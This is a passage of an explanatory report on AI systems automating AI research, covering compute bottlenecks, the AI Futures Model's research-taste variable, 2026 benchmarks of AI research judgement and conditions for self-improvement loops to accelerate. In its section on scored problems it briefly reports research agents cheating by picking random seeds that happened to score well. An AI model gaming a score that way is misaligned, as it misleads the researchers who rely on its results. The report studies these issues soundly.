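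Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. A fixed supply of compute makes this even less likely, because the students would be waiting to run experiments that Radford would have skipped.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute is the bottleneck, a developer should run no copies of an AI researcher unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans. Every copy runs on chips that could have run experiments. The conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that humans already supply more good ideas than the chips can test and that ideas are all a copy contributes. A copy with ordinary ideas could easily save more compute than it uses by stopping a failing training run on its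 second day. Still, the competition for chips is a reason that automated researchers who only match their human colleagues might add less than expected.

A little evidence about the size of q comes from a survey that Davidson mentions. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. These are guesses from only eight people, but six is about the largest speedup the formula gives for unlimited thinking at ρ = −0.4. If the guesses are roughly right, either ρ is higher than that or better thinking helps in a way that more thinking can't.

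### Judgement that goes out of date

A commenter on Davidson's article argued that researchers probably get their judgement from earlier experiments, so a shortage of compute would eventually limit their judgement too. The commenter added that a sense of what is novel and interesting goes out of date quickly as a field moves on. An AI system could learn much of that sense from papers and interviews, but the boost would be temporary, because knowing which experiments were worth running in 2024 isn't much use in 2027.

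A small model shows what follows. Let T stand for judgement, and suppose progress is k × T × E, so that it depends on both judgement and experiments. Researchers gain judgement at a rate of e × E, where e is how much they learn from each unit of experiment, and lose it at a rate of d × T × progress, because progress is what makes their knowledge obsolete. When gains and losses balance,

progress = E × √(k × e / d)

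Researchers who learn four times as much from each experiment make progress only twice as fast, because faster progress makes their knowledge go out of date sooner. Progress remains proportional to compute however well researchers learn. A one-off improvement in judgement, such as from a library of expert interviews, speeds up progress only temporarily.

Davidson replied that AI researchers would have far more relevant experience than people. He suggested that if advancing the frontier by one step takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while AI systems can learn from all 1,000 because copies pool what they find. In the small model, learning 100 times as much from the same experiments speeds up progress tenfold. The commenter agreed in part, but noted that people in the same laboratory also share much of what they learn, so the true advantage is smaller.

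This conclusion leaves more room for progress than a fixed ceiling would. Judgement can still be the best way to make up for a shortage of compute if the researchers who have it keep learning unusually well. If their judgement were copied from the best humans without any improvement in how they learn, the advantage it gives them would fade.

### Tasks that AI does badly

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that people start discussing the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) tries to answer these questions with a model that applies to any field of research.

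He divides research into many tasks, all of which humans can do and some of which machines can also do. The rate of progress depends on a CES average of the tasks' outputs, and for his main examples he sets the equivalent of ρ at −1, which makes it a harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output rises to infinity, the harmonic mean only doubles, because the other task still takes as long as it did.

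Jones then supposes that machines, which account for about a third of research spending, become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. With ρ at −1, the rate of progress rises by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, with microscopes and particle accelerators doing the rest, the factor is 1.44. Progress speeds up much more if AI takes over more of the human work.

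| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speedup, with machines infinitely good at their tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

On these figures, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines do about half of what human researchers now do, however intelligent the machines are. Jones applies this to Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which wouldn't deliver a tenfold speedup if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside the datacenter.

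In AI research, running experiments is the obvious task that thinking can't take over. Suppose compute is two-thirds of the budget and AI does everything else instantly and for free. Jones's formula again gives a factor of 2.25, but part of that gain comes from spending the saved salaries on more chips. If the developer can't get more chips, the gain is only a factor of 1.5. Tadepalli's model is similar, with σ at 0.61 and a share of tasks that only humans can do. Each halving of that share raises the ceiling on research almost sixfold. But he says his model does not cover bottlenecks in experimental compute, which automating human work does not remove.

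The reliability of these numbers depends on the value of ρ. Jones bases his value of −1 partly on his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study compared people on research teams, so it shows how colleagues' abilities combine, not how well thinking replaces chips. His other evidence is more persuasive. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up in proportion. Telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on human eyesight, with similarly undramatic results.

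None of those tools decided what to study, though. Jones's model treats choosing an experiment as one task among many, so being superb at it helps no more than being superb at any other task of the same size. But a good choice changes the value of all the other tasks. Flawless code and a month on ten thousand chips produce very little if the idea was bad. Largely for this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* declines to pick a formula for combining human researchers, AI and experimental compute. It says the right formula depends on "the returns to intelligence" and on how AI systems differ from people, and that economists understand neither very well.

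## Research taste as the measure of quality in the AI Futures Model

Most models of automated research either ignore researcher quality or convert it into extra workers. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues released in December 2025, gives it a separate variable called research taste. This covers how well a researcher sets directions, selects experiments and learns from the results. If AI systems ever cause an explosion in their own capabilities by improving software, Lifland and his colleagues expect better taste to be the main cause. They also consider taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers, the unit used in a comparable model by Davidson and Houlden.

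### From coding labour to research effort

The model first divides the work of writing code for experiments into many tasks. The share of these tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency, A). The tasks are combined in a CES function with ρ = −2, so doing more of one barely makes up for doing less of another. If AI did half the tasks instantly and for free, and the human coders all moved to the other half, coding labour would rise only 2.8-fold. If AI did nine-tenths of them, it would rise about 32-fold.

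The model then raises total coding labour, L, to the power λ, which is about 0.5. Serial speed has no separate role, so many slow AI copies count the same as a few fast ones if they do the same total work. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about serial bottlenecks.

Coding labour and experiment compute, E, together determine experiment throughput, X, or how quickly a company gets experiments done:

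X = (w × E^(0.65 × ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(λ × ρ))^(1/ρ)

The median value of ρ is −0.155, so labour can replace compute fairly well, but only up to a limit. The exponent of 0.65 accounts for diminishing returns to compute, so a tenfold increase in compute counts as about a 4.5-fold increase.

Research effort is taste, T, multiplied by throughput, which gives

growth rate of A = θ × T × X / A^β

In the AI Futures Model, research taste is a multiplier outside all the exponents, so doubling it doubles progress. Adding coders speeds up progress much less. With infinite coding labour, research would go 2 to 201 times faster (90% interval). If the true figure is 20, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold increase in coding labour would only about double throughput.

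### How much taste varies between people

The AI Futures Model assumes that human research taste follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53.

The mean is slightly above the median, because the distribution stretches further upwards than downwards. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of taste,

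s = ln(3.7) / 3.09 ≈ 0.42

mean taste = e^(s²/2) ≈ 1.09

If everyone at a company were as good as the 99.9th-percentile researcher, average taste would be about 3.4 times as high (3.7/1.09). The company would make progress about 3.4 times as fast with the same coders and chips. Getting the same gain from extra coders would take roughly 3,000 times as much coding labour, if infinite coding labour would give a 20-fold gain.

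### How AI taste improves and takes over

The model places AI systems on the same scale. An AI's position, in standard deviations above the human median, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, taste itself rises as a power of effective compute:

T ∝ (effective compute)^m

The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. In the median case under Lifland's parameters, m is about 0.248, so taste doubles whenever effective compute rises 16-fold. Going from the median human's taste to the top researcher's takes a nearly 200-fold increase in effective compute.

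AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs. The following figures assume that one AI replaces each displaced researcher.

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste | Company's average taste | Gain over humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 0.65 | 1.11 | 2% |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
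| 84th percentile | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
| 98th percentile | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 238% |

An AI with the taste of the median researcher barely helps, because it replaces only the weaker half of the staff, and the stronger half already contributed most of the taste. Most of the gain comes as the AI passes the best people. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that matches the top human's taste counts as a superhuman AI researcher, and by then it can do all AI research without people.

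### When taste alone keeps progress accelerating

After that point, better software raises the AI researchers' taste, and better taste improves the software. The AI Futures Model examines whether this loop could accelerate with no extra compute and no further improvement in coding, which it calls a taste-only singularity.

With training compute constant, effective compute rises in proportion to A, so T is proportional to A^m. With throughput constant as well, the equation becomes

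growth rate of A ∝ A^(m − β)

Growth accelerates if m is above β, meaning that taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. This is the condition r > 1 from the simple loop, with m in place of λ. The number of copies no longer matters, because each improvement now makes the researchers better rather than more numerous.

In Lifland's median case, β is about 0.315, which is larger than m, so each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer. The loop slows only gradually, since each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the last.

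Lifland is very unsure of these values, and across his full range of parameters the loop accelerates in 38% of simulations. In 17%, it accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's earlier model for the *AI 2027* scenario, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. These percentages mostly reflect the spread of Lifland's guesses. The group says that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive.

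In the full model, compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving, and many simulations that miss the threshold for a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes five years to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate is about two years and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half. Their estimates are shorter partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

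### Changes during 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two forecasters' median dates for the automation of coding roughly a year and a half earlier. It made only minor changes to the modelling of what happens afterwards, which sped up Kokotajlo's predictions slightly.

In the August 2026 update, Lifland changed the taste parameters themselves, because a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had persuaded him that AI taste was improving faster than he had assumed. He raised the slope, which sets how many standard deviations AI taste gains as effective compute grows, from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised the ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4. The same evaluation influenced the first estimates from Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model. Kokotajlo did not change his estimates, because his slope was already higher than theirs.

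The exponent m is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the ratio. The last column below uses this to estimate new values of m by scaling Lifland's original value of 0.248, assuming that all the slopes use the same unit.

| Estimates in the AI Futures Project update | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | Approximate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 |
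| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 |

If β were 0.315 for everyone, Lifland's loop would still stall and the other two would accelerate. This comparison is rough, because the forecasters may not agree on β, but it shows that fairly modest disagreements can put three people working on the same model on different sides of the threshold.

Another change, by contrast, slows progress after automation and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the December version, a better algorithm improved the AI researchers immediately. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run a developer needs before a new algorithm can produce a better model.

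### Evidence for the taste formula

The forecast for the period after coding is automated depends heavily on the slope, for which there was little direct evidence in December 2025. The AI Futures Model estimated it from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. This analogy is a sensible starting point but could easily mislead, because developers can train a model intensively on skills they can score, whereas it may take months to discover whether a research direction was good. Direct tests, such as Anthropic's TASTE benchmark of how well models judge research proposals, could eventually replace the analogy.

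The assumption that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor has some support from a survey of 12 people. If the assumption holds, the logarithm of taste should rise as steeply per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, so the ratio of the first slope to the second should be 1. The median ratio was very close to this, at 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the top researcher is the best of 100.

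The authors warned readers not to put much weight on this result. It comes from twelve people's guesses about how much more valuable some researchers' experiments are than others', and nobody records that difference. Even if the guesses were good, the result applies only to humans.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with its developers and then published a summary and critique. He said he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the human median could find research ideas 50 times better, which is roughly what the formula gives (3.7^(9/3)). Data on humans could not settle the question, because under a bell curve a person that far above the median would appear about once in 9 billion billion people.

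The AI Futures Model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median. This puts it a little over nine standard deviations above the median, with a taste of about 51. At Lifland's original m, reaching that level from median human taste would take about 7 million times as much effective compute.

The authors replied that the model also includes limits on taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. This answers the worry that taste might grow forever. But the later milestones depend on the formula being right for researchers much better than any human, which the reply doesn't show.

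The formula also leaves out experience, since AI taste depends on effective compute and not on how many experiments the AI has seen. One reader pointed out that coding tools let human researchers run more experiments, so they get more feedback and should develop taste faster. A commenter on Davidson's article argued that judgement comes from experiments and goes out of date as the field moves. If so, an AI short of experiments could have worse taste than its training compute suggests.

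### Leaders and averages

Kwa also objected to averaging taste across a company. If 3 of a company's 1,000 researchers have a taste of 3.7, then under the model they supply about 1% of the company's total taste, and losing them would slow progress by less than that. Kwa thought such people probably contribute much more, because they can set research directions for everyone else.

The authors largely accepted this. They had intended to replace the mean with something better but ran out of time. They expected a more faithful version to be complicated, because it would have to track how much experiment compute each human and AI controls. They added that the model also ignores the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other, as they would if each noticed good ideas that the other missed.

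If Kwa's objection is right, today's human companies have better effective taste than the model assumes, so AI has less to add at first. If good leadership already gives a company an effective taste of 2.5, replacing everyone with AI researchers at 3.7 speeds up progress by about 1.5 times rather than 3.4 times. AI systems that are merely better than the median researcher would add very little, since the leaders were already choosing much of that researcher's work. But the averaging rule only matters while some researchers are human. It doesn't affect m or β, so the condition for a taste-only singularity stays the same.

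Some of Kwa's other doubts suggest that the model could be too pessimistic. Its throughput parameters come from estimates of what human researchers would do with ten times the compute or unlimited labour. Superhuman researchers might get the same information from experiments that use less compute, or coordinate well enough to lose less from working in parallel. The authors agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different parallel penalties. Kwa wasn't sure whether such improvements differ from an increase in taste, which is a reasonable doubt because a researcher who learns the same thing from half the compute has also raised the value of each unit of experiment.

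He also suggested that coding and taste may lie on a continuous range from small tasks to large ones. If so, an AI would acquire taste gradually as it learned to handle longer projects, and the model's separate stages would be somewhat artificial. He thought that experiments on research taste were badly needed and already possible.

The number of parameters also bothered Kwa, because readers have to trust whoever estimated them. He later built an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33 and deliberately conservative assumptions, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa therefore suspects that existing trends would produce extremely powerful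 AI within a decade or so even if nobody built an AI with superhuman research taste.

### Why scientists' records vary more than taste

Taste in the model is spread much more evenly than scientists' recorded output. The best 1% of researchers have about 3% of the total taste, whereas the most prolific 1% of Lotka's chemists had 17% of the entries.

The two can both be right because they measure different things. Taste is the value of each experiment when everyone has the same coders and chips. A publication record also reflects money, assistants, career length and luck. A researcher with 3.7 times the median taste who runs ten times as many experiments as the median researcher will produce 37 times as much value. If taste is like one of Shockley's eight hurdles, output could vary enormously even though taste varies little. The model is also about people who already work at a leading AI company,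 where hiring has presumably screened out most of the weaker researchers.

Mistaking Shockley's 50-fold gap in publication rates for the ratio between top and median taste would change the forecast greatly. With everything else in Lifland's original median case unchanged, m would be about 0.74, more than twice β, and a taste-only singularity would look almost certain.

A much smaller error would also be enough, because in that median case m rises above β once the top-to-median ratio exceeds about 5.3. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was a sixfold speedup from an all-top staff. That is above the threshold, but the speedup may also reflect top employees being better at coding and many other things, not just having better taste.

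## How well current AI systems judge and carry out research

The AI Futures Model assumes that AI research taste improves steadily as effective compute grows. In 2026, several groups tested the research taste of AI systems, and the results ranged from barely better than guessing to better than human experts. The systems did best when they could see a score for their work. On such problems, a developer can run hundreds of attempts and keep the best, so numbers and speed can make up for poor judgement. Without a score, someone has to recognise which results are good, which AI systems still do badly.

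### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models predict which research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model answers correctly if it picks the proposal that researcher scored higher.

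Other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and the other 18 models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. The 60% is weak evidence of judgement, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 pairs would on average score nearly 60%. A better sign is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

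The researchers often disagreed too, agreeing on only 53% of pairs before any filtering. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It reached 68% only for judgements a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, and applying the two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal.

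This doesn't mean that researchers lack taste. Many of the proposals may have been about equally good, since they all came from one AI system and had survived several rounds of filtering. But it limits what a high score would mean, because a model with better taste than the ten researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

The models did make some clear mistakes, though. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

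### Predicting what will work

Testing predictions against outcomes avoids relying on expert opinion. TastyBench, an early attempt from 2025, tested whether three leading models of the time could rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how fast they gathered citations, based on the papers' main ideas. All three did about equally badly. Nobody gave humans the same test, and citations partly measure popularity.

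Popularity also complicates the forecasting test in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Models read a field's literature up to a certain date and proposed ideas, which the researchers compared with later papers. Qwen2.5, a small, older model, did better than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, which made them easier to match to later papers.

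In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models' judgment against outcomes that don't depend on popularity. They searched the records of AI agents' past work for points where an agent could have taken either of two directions and one turned out better. This gave 502 questions, 112 from AI research and the rest from software engineering. Fourteen models were given the work up to that point and chose a direction. To get a question right, a model had to choose the better direction with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

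The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, about what a model would get if it knew slightly under half the answers and guessed the rest. The models averaged 62% when the record already contained a decisive fact, but only 21% when the answer depended on substantial later work. Some of those answers may have been impossible for anyone to foresee, so the 21% doesn't necessarily reflect poor research taste. More reasoning made almost no difference to the two models Pan and colleagues tested it on.

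Records of past work can also serve as training data. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher model that had seen the outcomes, and the trained model then made better decisions on new tasks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a dataset for training small models to predict which of two competing ideas will win, with 11,488 pairs collected from 724 public leaderboards. If such training works at scale, AI research taste could improve faster than it has as a by-product of general progress.

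### Designing experiments

The best results for AI taste come from *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research. P-Zero's evaluation prompted Lifland's August revision.

Each of the eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a separate AI agent writes all the code so that the system's coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip, and their best attempt on each task set the human standard.

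Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore put its experimental taste at 2.3 times the expert's, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.4. By this measure, the taste of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months and was not accelerating.

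The figure of 2.3 comes from tasks that leave out choosing a problem, which may be where the best researchers have their largest advantage. The tasks also have a reliable score, usually available within ten minutes, so the figure may not apply to research in general. If it did, the AI would be close to the best researcher in a thousand, who has 3.7 times the median taste on the AI Futures Model's assumptions. On the same assumptions, the best of three experts has about 1.4 times the median, and an AI with 2.3 times as much taste as that expert would have 3.3 times the median.

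Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks to see how much it mattered. Claude Opus 5's taste fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts hadn't done the tasks without the score. The models still made progress because they almost always built their own substitute test.

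Part of the measured taste also comes from doing a lot of thinking quickly. The compute budget covers experiments but not the model's own reasoning, so a model can think as much as the 120-hour time limit allows. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it became about 38% more efficient, although the margin of error included no gain.

The models had some weaknesses as scientists. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Another model labelled 540 of the AI systems' solutions and found none with an invented component. It found none in the humans' submissions either, so the tasks probably gave little opportunity for invention.

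*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) proposes that better predictions would let researchers skip experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best model had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by late 2030, a much slower pace than the three-month doubling.

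### Many attempts at a scored problem

When attempts at a problem can be scored, developers can also run many agents at once. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI safety research. A larger model has to learn from training data labeled by a small model that makes many mistakes. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

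The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans spent their time tuning four existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail and would have ruled out. These approaches were cheap enough to try without first judging whether they would work.

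Using a score also creates problems. The agents cheated, for example by picking the random seeds that happened to score well. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on mathematics and coding problems, and one worked on both while the other failed on coding. When they applied one of the best methods to a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a similar setup on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested each method in about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. The best ones also reduced the bad behaviour on tests the agents had never seen and in larger models.

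The human comparison involved 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The agents continually saw how their ideas performed and improved them, which the humans couldn't do. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects lucky measurements.

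The number of ideas alone could have given the agents a large lead. There were about four human ideas for each behaviour. If ideas are independent and their value follows a bell curve, the best of 150 is expected to be about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. The agents could have won even if their average idea was considerably worse than the average human idea. In practice, the agents' ideas were far from independent. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach.

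Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those prices, a developer would do better to pay for hundreds of tries than to pay an expert to choose the first one.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

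The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each author found something interesting in the work, but no substantial progress on the question.

The agents' initial ideas were good and resembled those the authors had started with, but their later work was much worse. One agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours writing a paper about why nothing worked. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

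Both agents left more than half of their reasoning budget unused, so more thinking time or money would not obviously have helped. AI reviewers also identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by qualifying their claims instead of trying something new.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Hiding this might not have been possible, since reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) identified AI-written research proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the test. But when they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in much the same ways.

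### How much a score is worth

Running the agents a hundred times would have produced a hundred papers, but somebody would still have had to find the best one. If the papers' quality follows a bell curve and a judge picks the one that seems best, the quality of the chosen paper depends on how often the judge can correctly choose the better of two papers.

| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Quality of the chosen paper (standard deviations above average) | Papers needed for the same result with a perfect score |
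|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 1 |
| 60% (Fable 5 on TASTE) | 0.8 | 3 |
| 77% (experts on TASTE) | 1.9 | 20 |
| 100% (perfect score) | 2.5 | 100 |

With Fable 5 as the judge, a hundred papers are worth about three. Even three is an overestimate, because a researcher found the benchmark's pairs easy to tell apart.

AI systems currently contribute to scored problems mainly through their numbers and speed, and increasingly through their skill at designing experiments. On unscored problems, they do engineering that saves time for human researchers, who still choose the direction. The difference is one of degree, because the models in TasteVal could partly make up for a missing score by creating their own test.

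It isn't clear whether AI progress depends more on problems with an obvious score or on open-ended ones. Training a model more efficiently has an obvious score, at least on a small scale, but Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Someone also has to choose each score, and Wen and colleagues expect choosing them to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

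### Models that nobody has tested on these problems

The models that failed on unscored problems are no longer the newest. The most recent model Baig and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 5. Kirgis and colleagues used only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers. Neither group has published results for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn tested all three, but on scored tasks.

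In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls its model the best so far for software engineering. Better engineering alone probably wouldn't have changed the verdict on the older agents, since they had already completed the engineering.

Results often go a long time without an update because tests of open-ended research are expensive to repeat. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several tests that researchers ran only once, on models from 2024 and 2025. One possible solution is to turn open questions into scored ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents 15 open scientific problems with detailed marking schemes based on scientists' criteria for success. An AI grader can use these schemes to score each new model. But the scientists had to decide in advance what would count as success, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment were bad at judging when a problem was adequately solved.

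## Whether better and faster researchers keep the loop from stalling

AI systems can already design experiments well on some scored problems, and their research judgement may keep improving. In the simple loop, better software only adds copies, so progress slows whenever λ is below β. If better software also makes each copy faster or better at judging experiments, progress can accelerate in cases where adding copies alone would let it stall.

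### The general condition

Research effort is now speed times quality times N^λ, which gives

growth rate of A = θ × s × q × N^λ / A^β

Suppose each 1% improvement in software raises headcount by a%, speed by b% and quality by m%. Economists call these percentages elasticities. N is then proportional to A^a, s to A^b and q to A^m, so

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λa + b + m − β)

Growth accelerates if λa + b + m is above β, and stalls if it is below. Setting a to 1 and the other two to zero brings back the simple loop, and keeping only m gives the condition for a taste-only singularity. The parallel exponent reduces the contribution of headcount but not that of speed or quality, so at λ = 0.5 a 1% gain in quality counts as much as a 2% gain in headcount. (If better researchers just produce more ordinary work, quality belongs inside the exponent and m has to be multiplied by λ as well.)

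*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines any number of such loops by multiplying the elasticities along each loop and then adding the products. The elasticities can change over time, so a loop that passes the test today may fail it later.

If an improvement halves the compute that a copy needs, a developer can run twice as many copies or, at best, run the same copies twice as fast, but not both. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, the loop stalls if every gain goes into copies, which contributes 0.5, and accelerates if every gain goes into speed, which contributes 1. The developer needs to put at least 40% of the gains (measured in logarithms) into speed to avoid a stall. The real share would have to be higher, because faster copies cost more per token and experiments don't speed up along with the thinking.

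Speed also has a limit. Once the chips can't run a copy any faster, further improvements can only add copies or raise their quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a related limit on generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. If each generation of AI doubles A and takes at least a week to produce, A can't double more than once a week, however good the researchers are. Growth would speed up at first, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate until A reached its own limit.

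### One jump or a continuing gain

A single large improvement in quality doesn't change any elasticity, so it can't turn a stall into an acceleration, but it can still have a large effect. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, suppose headcount rises in proportion to A and researchers become ten times better on the day of automation, but never improve again. The growth rate jumps tenfold and then falls in proportion to A^−0.2. It returns to its initial level only when A^0.2 reaches 10, after software has improved 100,000-fold.

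In general, a one-time gain of q raises A by a factor of q^(1/(β − λ)) before growth falls back to its original rate. If β were 1 instead of 0.7, the same tenfold gain would raise A only 100-fold. One-time gains therefore matter most when β is only slightly above λ, so the loop only just stalls.

The following times assume that software initially doubles every six months.

| What improves | Eventual outcome | Years for A to rise 1,000-fold | Years for A to rise 100,000-fold |
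|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | Stall | 10.8 | 32.5 |
| Copies, plus one tenfold jump in quality | Stall | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Copies, plus quality rising as A^0.25 | Acceleration | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Speed only, without limit | Acceleration | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Speed up to 100 times, then copies | Acceleration, then stall | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The loop with the one-time jump is heading for a stall, but its software stays ahead of that in the loop with steadily improving quality for almost eight years. By then, software is about six million times better in both. The second loop takes this long to catch up because its continuing gain exceeds the threshold by only 0.05, so its growth rate doubles only after a million-fold improvement in A. If software reached its physical limits before the second loop caught up, the loop with the one-time jump would have been ahead the whole time.

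A speed limit of 100 times has a similarly mild effect. Growth is four times its initial pace when the limit is reached, and software improves another 1,000-fold before growth falls back to that initial pace.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Nobody has measured a, b and m directly for automated researchers. Forecasters instead start with r, the returns to research in past data, and adjust it. Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, most from Epoch AI.

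| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
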